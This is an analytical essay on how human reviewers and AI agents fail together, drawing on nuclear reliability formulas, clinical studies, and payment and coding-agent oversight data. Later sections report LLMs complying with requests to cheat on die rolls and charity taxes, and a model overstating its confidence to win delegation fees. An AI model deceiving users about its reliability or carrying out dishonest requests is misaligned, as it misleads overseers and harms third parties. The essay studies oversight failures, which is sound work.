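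This is a good argument against treating a 70% score as a measure of a laboratory's safety. But the 6% is right only if the two sets of errors are independent, which Radpour asserts without measuring. Radpour's reason is that a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision, but people and models could still share other causes of error, such as never having come across a rare reaction. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, though a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the errors were independent. Radpour does accept that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to wrong outputs, and asks for benchmarks that measure how far the errors overlap.

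The formula also ignores false alarms. An assistant that called everything a hazard would never miss one, so the calculated rate of joint failure would be zero. Radpour considers false alarms minor compared with a missed hazard. That is plausible for one false alarm, but a person who has dismissed 50 of them may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

### Dependence formulas from nuclear safety

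Dependence is the degree to which one member's error makes the other's error more likely. Nuclear engineers had to estimate it decades ago, because power plants often have one person check another's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, discuss a worker and a checker who are equally accurate. If their errors are independent, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual", the chance that the worker makes an error and the checker misses it is the square of one person's error rate.

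Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), reduces dependence to five levels: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Herberger and Boring (2016) give the formulas in *Human Failure Event Dependence* and trace them to the handbook. Their versions already include multiplication by the probability of the first error, so each gives a joint rate. The table shows that multiplication as a separate step and applies the formulas to Radpour's example, where the agent's miss rate is 30% and the person's miss rate without any dependence, *h*, is 20%.

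| Level of dependence | Person's miss rate on hazards the agent missed | With h = 20% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | h | 20% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19h) / 20 | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6h) / 7 | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| High | (1 + h) / 2 | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

Each formula is a weighted average of *h* and certain failure. At low dependence, it is as if the person repeated the agent's error one time in 20 and otherwise judged independently. The rate rises to one time in seven at moderate dependence and one time in two at high dependence. The end points match the handbook's description, in which the two error rates multiply at zero dependence and the checker misses all of the worker's errors at complete dependence.

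Radpour's gain of 14 points therefore shrinks to 12.8 at low dependence, 10.6 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence. An analyst can't tell whether the AI is worth having without knowing the level of dependence.

Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they are functionally related, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. Analysts should choose the higher level when in doubt, and be suspicious of any very low joint failure rate based on the assumption that one person reliably checks another. For a person and an agent, this suggests assuming more dependence if the reviewer reads only the agent's summary than if they open the original documents.

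Swain and Guttmann developed these levels for plant staff, and there is no particular reason why the same fractions should fit a person and a language model. They also rank their own formulas last of three options. The best is to measure the conditional error rates, which here means measuring how often this reviewer misses this agent's errors. If there are no data, the analyst can estimate those rates from the nature of the tasks, with the formulas as an aid.

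### Shared difficulty and reliance

In the last row of the table, the pair misses 30% of hazards, while the person alone would miss only 20%. Whether that can happen depends on why their errors coincide.

One possible cause is shared difficulty, where the same cases are hard for both. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the agent misses 30 and the person misses 20. Even if the agent also misses every hazard the person misses, only 20 get through. If the individual error rates stay fixed, the pair cannot miss more than its better member does, so the person can miss at most 20 of the agent's 30, or 67%. The complete-dependence row breaks this limit because it assumes the person misses all 30. Herberger and Boring make the general point with two events that have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.04. Complete dependence would mean that both happen 70% of the time, although the second happens only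 4% of the time.

The other cause is reliance, which means the person behaves differently because the agent is there, such as by checking less carefully. The 20% was measured before the person had the agent, so it may no longer describe them. The limit then no longer applies, and the pair can do worse than the person did alone.

Either cause can produce the same rate of joint failure. In both rows below, 18 of the 100 hazards get through, as in the high-dependence row above.

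| Cause | Person misses, of the agent's 30 misses | Person misses, of the 70 the agent found | Person's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Reliance | 18 | 14 | 32 |

In the first row, the person is as careful as ever, so urging them to concentrate would achieve little. A second agent with different weaknesses might help, as might information that neither the person nor the agent had. In the second row, the person has stopped checking properly wherever the agent raised no warning, so the remedy is to restore that checking. If the person's checking declines further and they come to miss 24 of the 30 that the agent misses, the laboratory would be safer without the agent.

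Swain and Guttmann draw a similar distinction between direct dependence, where one outcome changes the next task, and dependence through a common influence such as stress. They didn't find it very useful, because in human work almost all dependence acts through the person's state of mind. That seems reasonable for two tasks by one operator, but less convincing for a person and an agent. There, the remedy depends on the cause, and the analyst can separate the causes by asking for the person's answer before showing them the agent's.

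### Overlapping errors in clinical data

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, assembled data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis alone, then saw an AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues coded each case with three digits, for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. In a case coded 100, the clinician was right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician switched to a wrong answer.

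Clinicians gave their first answers before seeing the AI's, so they could not have copied its errors. Any overlap between their first errors and the AI's suggests that the same cases were difficult for both, while the 100 cases show clinicians relying on a wrong AI answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Both wrong at first, if independent | Both wrong at first, observed | Right first answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | Final answers more accurate than clinician and AI alone |
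|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 4.7% | 4.9% | 10% | Yes |
| Knee MRI | 4.7% | 5.4% | 9% | No |
| Endoscopy, colitis activity | 3.5% | 5.4% | 22% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 4.5% | 7.1% | 15% | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 12.2% | 20.1% | 14% | No |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 6.3% | 13.0% | 36% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 4.3% | 10.3% | 15% | No |

In all seven studies, the person and the AI were both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, though the difference is negligible for the spinal X-rays. In the ECG study, clinicians' first answers were wrong in 41% of all cases but in 67% of the cases the AI got wrong, close to the 70% that THERP's formula for high dependence gives. Assuming independence would have caused a much larger error for the ECGs than for the X-rays, so an analyst can't assume that the level of dependence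 found for one task applies to another.

This evidence has three limitations. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, so the overlap partly reflects where they chose to make it fail. Each clinician judged many cases, so the thousands of answers are not fully independent. The studies also tested right-or-wrong diagnoses, whereas a hazard search is mainly about omissions.

The parallel formula also leaves out one kind of failure. In 173 cases in the ECG study, the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The clinician kept the wrong answer in 102 of them. The formula counts these as successes because one member of the pair had the right answer. The clinicians' final answers were wrong in 34% of cases, well above the 20% in which both were wrong at first. When the person makes the final decision, the calculated rate of joint failure is therefore closer to a minimum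 than to an estimate of the actual rate.

### When the pair beats both of its members

The difference between the pair's result and that of its better member working alone is the pair effect. Campagner and colleagues call the pair's advantage synergy when the final answers are more accurate than both the person's and the AI's. Their conditions for it follow from counting cases. To compare the final answers with the AI's, one can ignore the cases where both are right or both are wrong. If the person never departs from an answer on which they and the AI agree, only two kinds of case are left:

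- 101, where the person was right and overruled the AI's error
- 010, where the person was wrong and overruled the AI's correct answer

So the pair beats the AI exactly when 101 is more common than 010. By the same reasoning, it beats the person when 011, an accepted correction, is more common than 100, an accepted error. A more general version covers people who sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI agreed on. If those rejections do more harm than good, the pair beats both the AI and the person only when the margin in each comparison is large enough to make up for the harm.

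In the ECG study, clinicians rightly overruled the AI 71 times and wrongly overruled it 102 times. Their final accuracy was 66%, above their own 59% but below the AI's 70%. In the colorectal study, clinicians rightly overruled the AI 954 times and wrongly overruled it 251 times. They also accepted 827 corrections and 540 errors from the AI. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI. So this pair was more accurate than either member, even though clinicians gave up more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. A high reliance rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the pair is worse than its members.

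Campagner and colleagues note that the AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI reduces the human corrections that synergy needs. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only seven studies and may have a simpler explanation. Clinicians who start 11 points behind the AI have to accept most of the AI's corrections to match it, and in the ECG study they accepted fewer than half.

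An analyst can use the conditions to identify precisely what went wrong in a pair that has already produced data. The conditions are of little use for predicting how a new pair will do, because they restate what it means to be more accurate. They also weight every error equally, which is acceptable for comparing accuracy but not for comparing harm.

### How the order of work changes the result

The clinicians' first answers were independent only because the studies made them answer first. In ordinary use, the AI often produces a draft and the person reviews it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models how this affects hazard analysis in safety engineering. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that a reviewer never considers because the AI's draft has already framed the problem. Siddique compares four ways of working, assuming that the person alone would find 85% of safety issues and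 the AI alone would find 65%.

| Way of working | Who does what | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, and someone then combines their findings | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person does the analysis and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

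The serial figure depends on how well the reviewer finds issues that the AI missed. Siddique starts from 85% and multiplies it by four factors. The draft's framing leaves 80% of the possible failures in view. Only 30% of the effort goes into looking for new issues, because checking the draft takes up the rest. Reviewers keep 70% of findings that the AI's draft doesn't support. And managers who have seen how fast the AI works cut the available time to 60%. The product is

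0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

So the reviewer finds under 9% of what the AI missed, which is an extreme case of reliance. By the parallel formula, the joint failure rate is 0.35 × 0.914, or 32%, whereas the person alone would have missed 15%.

Siddique acknowledges that none of these values comes from measurements of safety engineers at work. Some look too pessimistic. Someone who spends 30% of their time searching probably finds more than 30% of what a full search would find, since the obvious issues tend to come first. Time pressure may also be part of why reviewers stick to checking the draft, in which case multiplying the two factors counts some of its effect twice.

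The comparison is also uneven because it sets one reviewer against three independent analysts. With three reviewers, the serial formula gives 73%, and with one analyst, the independent formula gives 84%. The independent arrangement still does much better. But 84% is slightly less than the 85% the person is assumed to find alone, which is impossible if the individual rates are fixed and the final list includes everything either of them found. The assumed rate of shared blind spots is therefore too high to be consistent with that 85%.

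Siddique also derives how good the AI must be before serial review stops making things worse. The paper states a threshold of 74%, but its formula gives about 84% with the same inputs. On these assumptions, an AI would have to be almost as good as the person for its drafts to do no harm.

The advice to let the person look first is sensible even if the percentages are unreliable, and it fits well with how the clinical studies separated the two causes of error. It suits analysis better than delegation, though, because a principal who first did all the work would have no reason to use an agent. They could still do a sample of the work before seeing the agent's version, which would at least show how much their own judgement changes once they see it.

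### Several causes at once

The formulas so far put everything that affects the person into one conditional probability. A Bayesian network represents each cause separately. The analyst draws each cause as a node, draws arrows from it to whatever it influences, and gives each node a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states.

An invented example shows why this matters. A principal is tired on 20% of days. On those days they give vaguer instructions, so 3% of the agent's proposals are harmful, and they approve 60% of the harmful ones. On other days 0.5% of the proposals are harmful and they approve 10% of those. Averaged over all days, the agent makes harmful proposals 1% of the time and the principal's miss rate is 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2%, or two harmful approvals per 1,000 proposals. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of day separately:

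0.2 × 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.004

That is four per 1,000, twice as many. Tiredness makes the agent's proposals worse on exactly the days when the review is worse too.

In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) built a much larger network for a plant that separates gas from liquid under pressure. The "AI" in this work is mostly conventional automation, such as control loops, alarms and emergency shutdown systems, so the numbers are not evidence about language models. But the structure is familiar, because the automation acts and a person steps in if it fails.

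Wen first used a standard industrial method that multiplies the failure rates of successive layers of protection. The control system fails 1% of the time, the operator's response to an alarm 10%, the safety system 1% and the manual shutdown 1%, so the calculated probability of an accident is one in ten million. The network gave between 7.6 in a million and 1.1 in 10,000, roughly 76 to 1,100 times higher. Part of this gap arises because the network also used different and often much higher failure rates for the parts, so dependence does not explain all of it.

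The network's conditional tables come from expert knowledge and can strongly affect the result. One of Wen's tables gives a probability of 2.1% with noise alone, 10% with heat alone and 100% with both. If noise and heat acted independently, the combined figure would be about 12%. The 100% figure is a judgement, so the analyst should test how much the final answer changes with a lower one.

### Which inputs are measured

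Every one of these methods produces a percentage, but the inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Source | Inputs from data | Inputs from judgement or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Radpour | None in the 6% calculation | Both detection rates, and the independence of errors |
| Swain and Guttmann | Some human error rates from plants, industry and the military | Other error rates, the fractions in the formulas and the choice of level |
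| Campagner and colleagues | Counts of first, AI and final answers | Where the simulated AI systems went wrong |
| Siddique | None | Every parameter |
| Wen | Equipment failures from an offshore industry database, and human error rates from a nuclear one | Some failure rates and all the conditional tables |

The measured inputs are mostly error rates for the person or the AI alone. Only Campagner and colleagues have data on how the person responds when the AI is wrong, which matters most for the pair. Lack of data is an old problem in human reliability analysis. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and dependence on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

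An analyst without data on the pair can still calculate the result at several levels of dependence. If the decision is the same at low and high dependence, the missing data don't matter much. If the decision changes, the first thing to measure is how the person responds to the agent's errors.

### An illustrative payments calculation

The figures in this example are invented. An agent prepares 1,000 supplier payments a month, and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks each payment before it goes out. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 wrong payments go out each month. If the same reviewer catches only 50% after some uneventful months, 5 wrong payments go out each month, even though the agent is as accurate as before.

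The decline could mean that the reviewer has become less sharp, or that they no longer open every payment. If *r* is the share they actually examine and *m* is their miss rate when they do, then

P(approval | wrong payment) = (1 − r) + r × m

If *m* stays at 20% and *r* falls to 62.5%, the approval rate for wrong payments rises to 50%. The reviewer still checks five out of eight payments as well as before, but approves the other three without reading them. This might be visible in the software's log of how long each payment stayed open, but a training course on spotting errors would not fix it.

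The same five errors can occur when some cases are hard for both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose that five of the month's ten wrong payments have amounts that don't match the invoice, and the other five are based on forged invoices. The reviewer catches 80% of the mismatches but only 20% of the forgeries, because a forged invoice matches its payment. One mismatch and four forgeries get through. If the company had tested the reviewer by planting mismatched amounts, it would have recorded a catch rate of 80% and expected two errors a month. The remedy in this case is to phone the supplier and confirm the bank details.

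A better agent doesn't necessarily reduce the total. If the company installs one that gets only 0.5% of payments wrong, but the reviewer relaxes in response and catches 50% of the errors instead of 80%, the number of wrong payments that go out rises from 2 to 2.5. The new agent's error rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep the total at 2. How far people actually relax has to be measured in experiments.

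The company should also compare the pair with the process it replaced. If the reviewer used to prepare all the payments by hand and got three a month wrong, the pair makes one fewer error a month at a catch rate of 80% and two more at 50%.

If nobody has measured the catch rate on the agent's own errors, the THERP formulas can provide a range. A reviewer who misses 20% of unrelated errors would let through, on average, 2 of the agent's wrong payments a month at zero dependence, 2.4 at low, 3.1 at moderate and 6 at high. If errors occur independently and two get through in an average month, five or more will get through in about one month out of 19, so a single bad month is weak evidence that the reviewer has become careless. Counting errors also gives a duplicate payment of 20 francs the same weight as a transfer of 50,000 francs to a fraudster, so the company also needs the sums involved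 to work out how much is at risk.

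## Measuring how the person and the agent change each other

The payments company could test its agent on 1,000 old invoices and its reviewer on another 1,000. It would learn how often each makes a mistake, but not how often the reviewer approves a payment the agent got wrong. That depends on whether the same invoices are hard for both and on how much the reviewer relies on the agent, and neither test measures these.

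The separate scores of a person and an agent don't determine how well they do together. Suppose each answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The person then makes the final choice, but never changes an answer on which the two agree. If both were wrong on the same 20 questions, the pair gets 80 right. If they had no errors in common, they disagree on 40 questions, and the pair gets anywhere from 60 right (if the person always picks the wrong answer) to 100 (if the person always picks the right one).

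The three-digit codes that Campagner and colleagues used for the clinical data show this more generally. A full description of the pair gives the share of cases with each of the eight possible codes. That takes seven numbers, since the eighth share is whatever remains, and testing the person and the agent separately gives only two.

The same problem occurs with real data. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. The pair effect was minus 4 points for the reviews and plus 9 for the birds, a difference that could not be predicted from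 the AI's accuracy alone.

### Testing the person, the agent and the pair

An experiment with three conditions can provide the missing numbers. Some people do a set of tasks alone, others do them with the agent, and the agent does them alone. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups don't differ in skill. Comparing the pair with the person alone shows whether the agent helps. Comparing the pair with the better of its two members gives the pair effect.

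For a risk calculation, the most useful tasks are those the agent gets wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that people working alone make errors on 20% of all tasks but on 35% of the tasks the agent gets wrong. Because they never saw the agent's answers, the extra 15 points come from those tasks being hard for both people and the agent. If people working with the agent get 60% of those tasks wrong, the further 25 points come from relying on the agent. The 60% is the conditional probability used in the joint failure formula, and the relative size of the two effects shows which remedy to try.

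The before-and-after variant in the clinical studies needs fewer people and shows the pattern in each case. However, someone who has already committed to an answer may rely on the AI less than someone who sees its draft first, so the variant can understate reliance in ordinary work.

Rare errors are hard to study. If an agent gets 1% of payments wrong, researchers need about 10,000 payments to observe 100 errors. They can plant errors instead, but the planted errors have to resemble the agent's own. Testing a reviewer with mismatched amounts, for example, doesn't show whether they would catch forged invoices. An agent may also behave differently each time, so researchers have to run each task several times and record what the agent did.

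### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments that had all three conditions. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

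Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than their better member (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average pair falls at about the 41st percentile of its better member's results.

The average conceals large differences:

| Type of comparison | Pair effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
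| The person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI is better alone | −0.54 |

In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. That would explain why the results differed between the bird and hotel review tasks.

The benchmark is demanding because it uses whichever member scored higher in the experiment, and someone setting up a pair may not know in advance which member that will be. When the two scores are close, the higher one is also partly due to luck.

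According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign that newer AI was closing the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked only at generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, and again found that pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better member of the pair alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The other comparisons can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the person adds anything to it.

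In the 2026 update, pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to tell whether it helped. It also found no significant effect from having the AI explain its answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and reached more optimistic conclusions about explanations and about telling people afterwards whether they had been right. The 2026 update also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. None of this establishes cause, because studies that divide the work or add explanations also differ from the rest in other ways.

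The 2026 figures themselves also warrant caution, because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

An analyst with no data on a particular pair should not assume that adding a human reviewer to a stronger AI will make the results more accurate. The reviewer may still be worth having, because these averages put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale and so would not show the value of a reviewer who makes many small mistakes but stops the one transfer that would ruin the company.

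### How delegation changes what people ask for

In most of these experiments, the person wants the right answer, but delegation can also change what people want done. The main evidence comes from the 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

The study used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls, reported the number on each and received one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

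In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. The second study had 801 people, and those in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were close to the first study's.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
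| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a vague instruction lets them profit without spelling out the lie. That fits the order of the last three rows, but it explains the second row less well, since someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall so far in that row. Delegation itself may make cheating easier, even when the instruction is explicit.

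The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven positions, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But the settings do not look random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of the cheating was at the fullest level, whereas random settings would have put a sixth of it there. The results also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories. The direction of the effect therefore seems solid, but some of the 85% may simply have chosen a setting near the middle.

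A test of the person alone would have recorded a 95% honesty rate. If an analyst had used that figure in a joint model, the model would have badly mispredicted the instructions that a principal with a profit dial would give the agent.

### From requests to outcomes

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine, again for reporting die rolls. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, which was similar to the share with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

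Human and machine agents differed in how often they carried out the instructions. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned a bonus for reporting what the principal wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, when told to cheat as much as possible, they complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a later test on the 55 such instructions written for machines, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

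In a fourth study, 695 principals earned income in a sorting task and told agents how much of it to declare. A 35% "tax" on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so cheating now deprived a charity of money. Human agents fully complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and the machine agent with 61%.

The pair's rate of full cheating is the rate at which the person requests it multiplied by the rate at which the agent complies. People asked for full cheating in 110 of the 780 die-roll instructions (14.1%) and 145 of the 1,390 tax instructions (10.4%).

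| Task and agent | Requests for full cheating | Compliance | Full cheating per 1,000 delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll, human agent | 14.1% | 42% | 59 |
| Die roll, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 93% | 131 |
| Tax, human agent | 10.4% | 26% | 27 |
| Tax, machine agent | 10.4% | 61% | 64 |

With the same principals and the same requests, replacing the human agent with a machine more than doubles the rate of full cheating. The multiplication is valid because the researchers measured compliance on the requests that the principals had written. A refusal rate from a general safety benchmark could not replace this measurement, because it would come from different requests.

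The comparison also depends on how harm is measured. When principals asked for full tax evasion, human agents filed an honest return 35% of the time, a partly false one 39% of the time and a wholly false one 26% of the time. The machine's figures were 35%, 4% and 61%. The two kinds of agent did equally badly on these requests if any false return counts as a harm. But the machine did worse if the harm is the amount withheld from the charity, because human agents often cheated less than they were asked to.

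The real total could be higher than the table suggests for two reasons. First, machines make delegation easier, so Köbis and colleagues expect people to delegate more, which would increase total cheating even if the rate stayed the same. Second, people can choose their agents. In a supplementary study, principals who saw how agents had reported past rolls preferred the dishonest ones. If the people most inclined to cheat also pick the most compliant agents, multiplying the two averages underestimates the total, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the tired principal.

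Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from complying with requests to cheat. They wrote three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting rolls. They placed each message either in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with every message in either position. The other three still mostly complied unless the ban came at the end of the principal's message.

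This is a weak safeguard in practice. A principal who wants to cheat will not add a ban on cheating. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee what form dishonesty could take in each task.

All four models date from before 2025, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. The request rates should stay accurate for longer because they describe people. An analyst can keep the method and remeasure only the compliance rates by giving similar requests to the agent the company uses, with its normal instructions and permissions.

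### How closely people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise an agent they use every day, which experiments with die rolls cannot show. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude models, including sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. New users switched approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

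Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the person caught an error. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare different people. Anyone who completed 750 sessions within about five months is an unusually heavy user, and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

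Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. If risky work follows the same pattern, people are least often involved where the agent's mistakes could do the most harm. But complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the agent's work later.

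None of this shows whether people notice a dangerous action when the agent asks them about one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time.

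An automatic checker, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It would have allowed 6 that testers stopped. The other two cells in this table follow from those counts.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Checker allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Checker blocked | 800 | 137 |

If the two sets of errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the testers and the checker. In fact 110 did, so the dependence was slight. The testers were poor reviewers, stopping only about 5% of the 116 commands that the checker let through. Adding their review to the checker would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

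That last figure assumes people would behave the same way with the checker in place, and Anthropic did not report testing the two together. Someone who sees three requests a day instead of 100 might read them properly, or might assume that the checker has already dealt with anything serious. Finding out which happens requires running the third condition of the three-condition design.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may well be more careful with their company's code. Records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the checker. But these figures are harder to interpret, because users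 chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

Users pay attention to some questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, while permission requests arrive by the dozen and most are harmless. The difference is surely due in part to people rejecting plans just because they dislike them. Still, a company that wants users to review an agent's actions properly would probably do better to ask fewer questions, about larger decisions.

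### How supervision changes over repeated rounds

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A trial that ended after ten requests would have overstated the value of human review in a long session roughly threefold. Some of the decline may be because the testers who reached 50 requests were those who clicked through fastest.

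The agent's requests did not change in response to the tester, so this is an effect of repetition on the tester alone. In a feedback loop, each member of the pair changes what the other does next, and Claude Code's settings make such a loop possible. A user who is tired of approving the same kind of command can tell the software not to ask again, and the agent then runs such commands without the user reviewing them first. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have done this for command-line commands or have switched off permission checks entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks already off. In those sessions, the *r* in the earlier formula, the share of actions that the person examines before they happen, is zero unless another control makes the agent stop and ask.

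An agent may also learn what wins its user's trust. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this as a game over repeated rounds. In each one:

1. The agent learns whether its chance of completing a task is high or low.
2. It tells the user that its confidence is high or low, truthfully or not.
3. The user either does the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pays the agent a smaller fee to try.
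4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded and revises her opinion of its honesty and ability. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about the agent.

The user should delegate when the chance of success is above

ρ* = 1 − (e − c) / r

where *r* is the value of the finished task, *e* the cost of her own effort and *c* the fee. If the task is worth 100, her effort costs 40 and the fee is 10 (invented figures), she should delegate when the agent is more than 70% likely to succeed.

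An honest agent would help the user decide, but some agents in the model care only about fees, which they collect even if they fail. Arghal and colleagues prove that full honesty cannot last among such agents, at least in the two-round version of the game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff, collect the fee and lose nothing.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

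A second test used real multiple-choice questions in mathematics, and here the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, it reported 82% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 10 points to 19. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside. If a company reviewed only the answers below 90% confidence, the error rate among the unreviewed answers would double, from 13% to 26%, although the agent would still report at least 90% confidence in them.

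Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusts the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from delegation. Even if she knew exactly how the agent distorts its reports, 71% of that loss would remain, because she cannot tell good prospects from bad ones when the agent reports both as "high".

The user in this work is a mathematical rule, and the researchers gave the model its incentive to win fees. The results show what a model does when it has that incentive, but not how many agents in use have it. They are still a good reason not to judge an agent's calibration by testing the agent alone, because what the model reported depended on how the user would act on it.

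### Which findings carry over to high-stakes work

Some of these results come from settings much closer to serious harm than others.

| Finding | Closest evidence to high-stakes work | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs often do worse than a stronger AI alone | Experiments with doctors among the participants | Rare and very costly errors |
| People approve dangerous actions, and more so after many requests | Paid testers in a mock coding environment | Reviewers who would bear the loss |
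| People ask for more cheating when they can be vague | A gain of up to 25 cents | Large sums, detection and punishment |
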